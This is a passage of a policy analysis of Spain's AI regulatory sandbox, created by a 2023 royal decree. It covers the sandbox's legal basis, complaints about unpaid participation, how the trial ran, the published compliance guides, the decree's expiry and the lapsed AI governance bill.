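Article 59 gives participants a legal basis for reusing personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, critical infrastructure or public services. The provider must need the data to meet a requirement for high-risk systems and be unable to use anonymous or synthetic data instead. It must also keep the data in an isolated environment, prevent the processing from leading to decisions about the people concerned,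 and delete the data afterwards.

In the Spanish trial, participants needed a basis in existing data protection law for everything they did. Article 59 of the AI Act might have helped the health companies or the project for Galicia's emergency centre. It would probably not have helped Dedomena, since commercial credit scoring is not one of the areas the article lists.

Ponce Solé observes that the Spanish scheme does not meet the conditions of Article 57, which came after the decree, but expects it to work in a very similar way. That comparison is fair for the daily work of guidance, testing and reporting, but less accurate for the participants' legal position.

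### Guided compliance or a sandbox?

A scheme that exempts nobody from any rule looks more like guided compliance than a sandbox. The European Commission's 2023 guidance on better regulation supports this objection. As Ponce Solé summarises it, a sandbox usually includes a temporary relaxation of the rules, with safeguards to protect consumers and the public. Spain's 2020 financial sandbox is closer to that model. The company negotiates a testing protocol with its supervisor, and the law appears to permit exceptions during the tests.

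Ponce Solé nevertheless accepts sandboxes without exemptions, arguing that better or more personal guidance on complying with the rules can be enough. By his account, most Spanish sandboxes can relax rules, but a few, such as the one run by the town of Alcoi, cannot. The AI scheme cannot relax rules either.

Ponce Solé also distinguishes a sandbox, in which companies try out a product or service, from an experimental regulation, in which the government tries out a rule. Spain's scheme did not clearly fit either description, because many of the products were already on the market and the EU had fixed the rules. SEDIA mainly tested its own guidance and how much work compliance would take. "Guided compliance" is therefore a more informative description than "sandbox", although the scheme was a sandbox in Spanish law.

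The government had good reasons for this design. It argued in the preamble that the trial would produce guides and teach the administration about a fast-changing technology, and it described participation as collaborative learning. Exemptions would have defeated that purpose, because SEDIA could not learn how hard the requirements were to meet if participants did not have to meet them. Spain also had little to exempt them from, because a royal decree cannot suspend the GDPR or EU product law, and the AI Act's high-risk rules were not yet in force.

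Much the same objection applies to the EU's own sandboxes. Ahern writes that companies may be put off by, among other things, the sandboxes' inability to relax legal rules and worries about confidentiality. Protection from fines makes an honest mistake less costly, but participants still have to obey the law.

### The complaint about unpaid work

The start-ups that complained in October 2023 were more concerned about the burden of taking part than about exemptions. Besides Shakers and TalentFY, Sifted spoke to Antonio Tripiana of Deale, a thirty-person company that uses AI to match investors with businesses. Tripiana said developing AI models and integrating them into a platform was hard enough without having to think about regulation.

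Justo Hidalgo, the chief AI officer of the industry group Adigital, expected the process to be difficult and expensive and to take months. He proposed a public subsidy. Without one, he said, the costs could push start-ups to take fewer risks or leave Europe, and founders would have to ask their investors to pay for a regulatory team as well as technical and commercial ones. He also wanted something like a quality badge for companies that could show full compliance.

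Artigas, who headed SEDIA at the time, refused any subsidy on the grounds that it would be discriminatory, and the decree then ruled out payment in money or in kind. Participants could receive a certificate of participation, which only partly met Hidalgo's wish for a badge.

Artigas had a point about fairness. Participants already stood to receive individual advice that their competitors would not, and paying them as well would have widened the gap that worried the competition authority. But unpaid work is easier for Airbus than for a company with no lawyer, and the scheme's guides were meant to help small companies above all. A modest payment to small participants only, for the time they spent testing and correcting the guides, would have been easier to defend than a general subsidy, because that work was for everyone else's benefit.

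## How the tests ran, what they produced and how long the decree lasted

SEDIA admitted the twelve providers on 24 April 2025 and planned to finish the trial by the end of 2025. It held the closing event on 12 June 2026, more than five months late. González Veracruz presented diplomas to the providers of the eleven systems that had completed the trial and to the experts who had advised them.

The work itself may have ended closer to the planned date. On 11 December 2025 the minister, Óscar López, announced a set of guides based on the trial. According to the press release, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), participants had already analysed their obligations and adapted their systems. But the ministry did not give dates for the separate phases, so the last one may have continued into 2026.

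The original schedule gave a provider only eight months to receive training, adapt its system, assess it and start monitoring it in use. The decree allowed three months to correct a failed declaration of compliance, so a single failure could have taken up more than a third of the time.

### The three phases

When the trial closed, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) divided the work into three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally received support in complying with the AI Act.

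The English version, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), calls the last phase "verification of compliance". The difference matters because an authority can support a company's efforts without checking whether they worked. The decree required SEDIA to review each provider's self-assessment, so some verification should have taken place. But neither version mentions the declaration of compliance or how many providers passed at the first attempt.

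It also left out post-market monitoring, the decree's entire second stage. The eleven diplomas suggest that the providers completed this stage, since the decree reserved its certificate for organisations that had finished every phase. Neither release includes the length of the monitoring or its findings.

The English version also misleadingly refers to "44 applications from 18 SMEs, 6 startups", which implies that these companies submitted all the applications. In April 2025 the ministry had used the same numbers for the small companies and start-ups it expected to take part, including the partners of the twelve providers. The Spanish version gives the 44 applications without this breakdown.

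### The advisers and the other authorities

The ministry described its contribution as training and high-level public consultancy, which its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence provided. SEDIA also appointed a group of expert advisers and consulted them while participants adapted their systems.

The decree required the advisers to have a background in universities, professional bodies, associations or business. At least one had to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of another field, such as law, ethics, security or gender. The ministry did not say in its two releases how many advisers it appointed.

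Four public authorities also took part: AESIA, the data protection agency (AEPD), the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency (AESA). The ministry did not explain what each did. The Bank of Spain had an obvious interest in Dedomena's credit scores, and the AEPD in the two biometric systems. AESA was presumably interested in Airbus, although Airbus entered an assistant for workers rather than an aircraft system.

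The ministry gave these four as examples, so there may have been others. It named no health authority, although three of the twelve systems were medical. The hardest question for those companies was probably how to combine the AI Act with the rules on medical devices, so a medical device regulator would have been the most useful one to involve.

### Eleven of twelve

The ministry has not named the system that failed to finish or given a reason. In December 2025 it listed all twelve providers as having taken part. That system's provider may have left later, or the ministry may have just copied the list of providers it had admitted.

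The provider may have withdrawn, SEDIA may have removed it, or it may have stayed until the end without completing every step. If it could not meet the requirements after a year of free advice, that would be the most important result of the trial, whereas a withdrawal because its staff were busy would reveal little about the AI Act.

Neither release mentions a replacement. By August 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital had stopped drawing attention to the missing system. Its *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), a survey of the government's AI policies, describes a sandbox with twelve systems from twelve Spanish companies, although one of the twelve providers was a research foundation.

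The ministry's announcements also omit the participants' own accounts, quoting López in December and González Veracruz in June but no one from a company. González Veracruz told the closing event that the participants had turned the project into "much more than a theoretical exercise" and that regulation could make companies more competitive. She did not say how many hours the participants had worked, how much money they had spent or how many faults they had corrected. Those figures would have helped settle the 2023 dispute over whether small companies could afford to take part.

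### The guides

The main public result was the set of guides that López announced in December 2025 and AESIA published on its website. Two introduce the AI Act, and thirteen cover technical requirements such as risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity. There are also checklists for each obligation, which companies can use to organise their internal procedures. The ministry later counted 16 guides, probably by treating the checklists as the sixteenth.

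There are more technical guides than requirements in the decree, which lists eight. One likely reason is that SEDIA also had to provide specifications for quality management and post-market monitoring. Some of the eight requirements are also broad enough to need more than one guide. For example, the decree groups accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity into a single requirement, although they involve quite different work.

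On risk management, for example, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then estimate how serious they are, including when people misuse the system in predictable ways, and take measures against them. It must also test the system and repeat the process throughout the system's life, using what it learns from monitoring.

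In an invented example based on Galicia's emergency centre, a provider discovers that its software often gets place names wrong when processing call transcripts. An ambulance could then go to the wrong village. The provider could improve the software's list of local names and show the operator the original transcript beside the result. It would then test the system on difficult calls and record any remaining errors. If operators later stopped checking the transcript because the software was usually right, the provider would have to treat that as a new risk.

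#### How much the trial changed them

SEDIA was supposed to correct its preliminary guides in response to the participants' comments. The ministry wrote in June 2026 that it had developed and improved the guides during the trial. In August it added that the guides brought together the participants' good practices.

Neither claim came with an example. Without a comparison of the preliminary and final guides, or at least a list of the changes, it is difficult to tell what SEDIA learned from the twelve systems and what it could have written after reading the AI Act carefully. The trial very likely had some influence, since the participants worked with the guides for months.

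If the final phase did continue into 2026, SEDIA published the guides before it had all the results. The ministry's plan at the closing event allows for more material. In the Spanish version, AESIA's next steps include the "publication and dissemination" of the technical and good-practice guides, although the ministry described the technical ones as already published. The English version mentions only dissemination.

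#### What they are worth to a company

The guides are not binding and carry much less weight than the harmonised standards that will apply to high-risk systems. The ministry presented them as a practical reference until those standards are ready. A company that follows the guides can still break the AI Act, and a certifying body does not have to accept that as proof of compliance.

The guides can still save a small company a lot of time, particularly one without a lawyer. The ministry gave them a modular structure with different levels of detail, so that companies could choose the parts they needed. The guides also partly addressed the competition authority's concern that participants would gain an unfair advantage. Participants kept the benefit of individual advice, but other companies received the guides less than eight months after SEDIA had chosen the participants, and before the high-risk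 requirements applied to anyone.

### The conclusions report

The decree made the guides optional but required a report on the trial. Under Article 22, SEDIA "could" offer guides. Under the second additional provision, it "will publish" a report on its website with conclusions, good practices and recommendations.

The ministry appears to have produced the optional guides but not the compulsory report. In December 2025 it wrote that the guides recorded the conclusions of the exercise. It did not mention a separate report in its account of the closing event, and its August 2026 survey listed only the guides as published results. The ministry may believe that the guides fulfilled its duty to report. That would be a generous reading of the decree, because instructions for future providers are a poor substitute for an account of what happened to the twelve systems.

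The decree set no deadline for the report, so SEDIA could argue that the report was not late. It is less clear whether the duty to publish it survived the decree's expiry. Obligations that arise while a regulation is in force do not normally end when it expires, but nobody seems likely to go to court to enforce this duty. SEDIA could still publish the report voluntarily, and participants' trade secrets would not prevent it from giving totals, such as the number of failed self-assessments.

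The ministry did not list the optional self-assessment software among the trial's results, but the checklists do part of the same job.

### When the decree lapsed

The decree took effect on 10 November 2023 and was to last 36 months or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain, whichever came first. It had therefore expired by 10 November 2026, but the exact date is debatable because the Act applies in stages.

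| Possible end date | What happened then | What this would have meant for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and bans began to apply | The decree would have lapsed before SEDIA scored the applications |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models and national authorities began to apply | It would have lapsed about three months after SEDIA admitted the participants |
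| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application | It would have lapsed seven weeks after the closing event |
| 10 November 2026 | The 36-month limit ran out | It would have lapsed five months after the closing event |

The first two dates are implausible because the decree refers to the application of the regulation as a whole, and because SEDIA kept running the trial after both dates.

The choice between the other two readings is closer. The stronger one is that "applicable" refers to the general date of application in the Act's own text, 2 August 2026, which has exceptions for certain parts. This fits the decree's wording best, since the drafters could easily have referred to the high-risk requirements if they had meant only those. The other reading, that "applicable" meant those requirements applied, has some support because the government had created the trial to test them. The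 EU postponed them in July 2026, so on this reading the decree lasted until the 36 months ran out.

The trial had closed before either date, so an earlier expiry would only have prevented SEDIA from opening another call under the decree between August and November. The decree allowed further calls, but there is no sign that SEDIA opened one in those months.

An extension is also unlikely. The decree contains no procedure for one, so the government would have needed to pass another royal decree. By June 2026 it was planning for the next sandboxes to operate under a new law instead.

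### The bill that was meant to replace it

On 26 May 2026 the cabinet approved a bill on the good use and governance of AI. It would have named the Spanish authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act, set penalties and given future sandboxes a permanent legal basis. The lower house of parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados, sent the bill to the economy committee and accepted amendments until 30 June (*Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026).

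The bill would have transferred responsibility for running the main sandbox from SEDIA to AESIA. *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, explains that AESIA would have run the sandbox that the AI Act requires of each member state. Other authorities could have created additional sandboxes in the sectors they supervised, such as one run by the Bank of Spain for financial AI. The AI Act and the European Commission's implementing rules would also have governed all of these sandboxes.

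Some of the bill's conditions would have corrected weaknesses in the 2023 decree. An authority opening a sandbox would have had to show that it had sufficient resources, whereas the decree required SEDIA to use its existing resources. It would also have had to publish annual reports, which would have made it harder to end a trial without a public account of the results. Authorities responsible for policy in the relevant sector would have had to take part, as would, where appropriate, those that protect fundamental rights. The decree let SEDIA decide whether to invite them.

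The government promised companies more than this. Its slides on the bill, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, listed the "elimination of regulatory risks" among the effects of sandboxes. No sandbox under the AI Act can offer that, because Article 57 protects companies only from fines.

### What was in place by December 2026

Parliament did not pass the bill. On 5 October 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved the next day, as González Senosiain (2026) pointed out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other legislative proposals still in progress at the dissolution. The new parliament can debate them only if someone presents them again.

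That could take some time. After an election, the outgoing cabinet stays on as a caretaker government, and Article 21 of Law 50/1997 bars it from presenting bills. Unless a parliamentary group introduces a similar text first, the AI bill must wait for a new government, which may want to change it.

AESIA's plan for new sandboxes is now in difficulty. At the closing event in June, the agency announced that it would open further calls under the bill, but none appears to have followed. The AI Act's 2024 text required every member state to have a national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, but the EU revised the Act's timetable that July. Spain's first trial closed before the August deadline, so it could not count as a sandbox in operation.

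The government could also create another temporary testing environment through a new royal decree under Article 16 of the start-up law. It based the 2023 decree on that article, which does not depend on the AI bill. A decree would be quicker than a law, but it would not by itself give AESIA all the powers in the bill, and the government would need to ensure that the new scheme met the conditions of Article 57 of the EU AI Act. A caretaker cabinet would also face the question about its powers that the cabinet left unanswered in November 2023.
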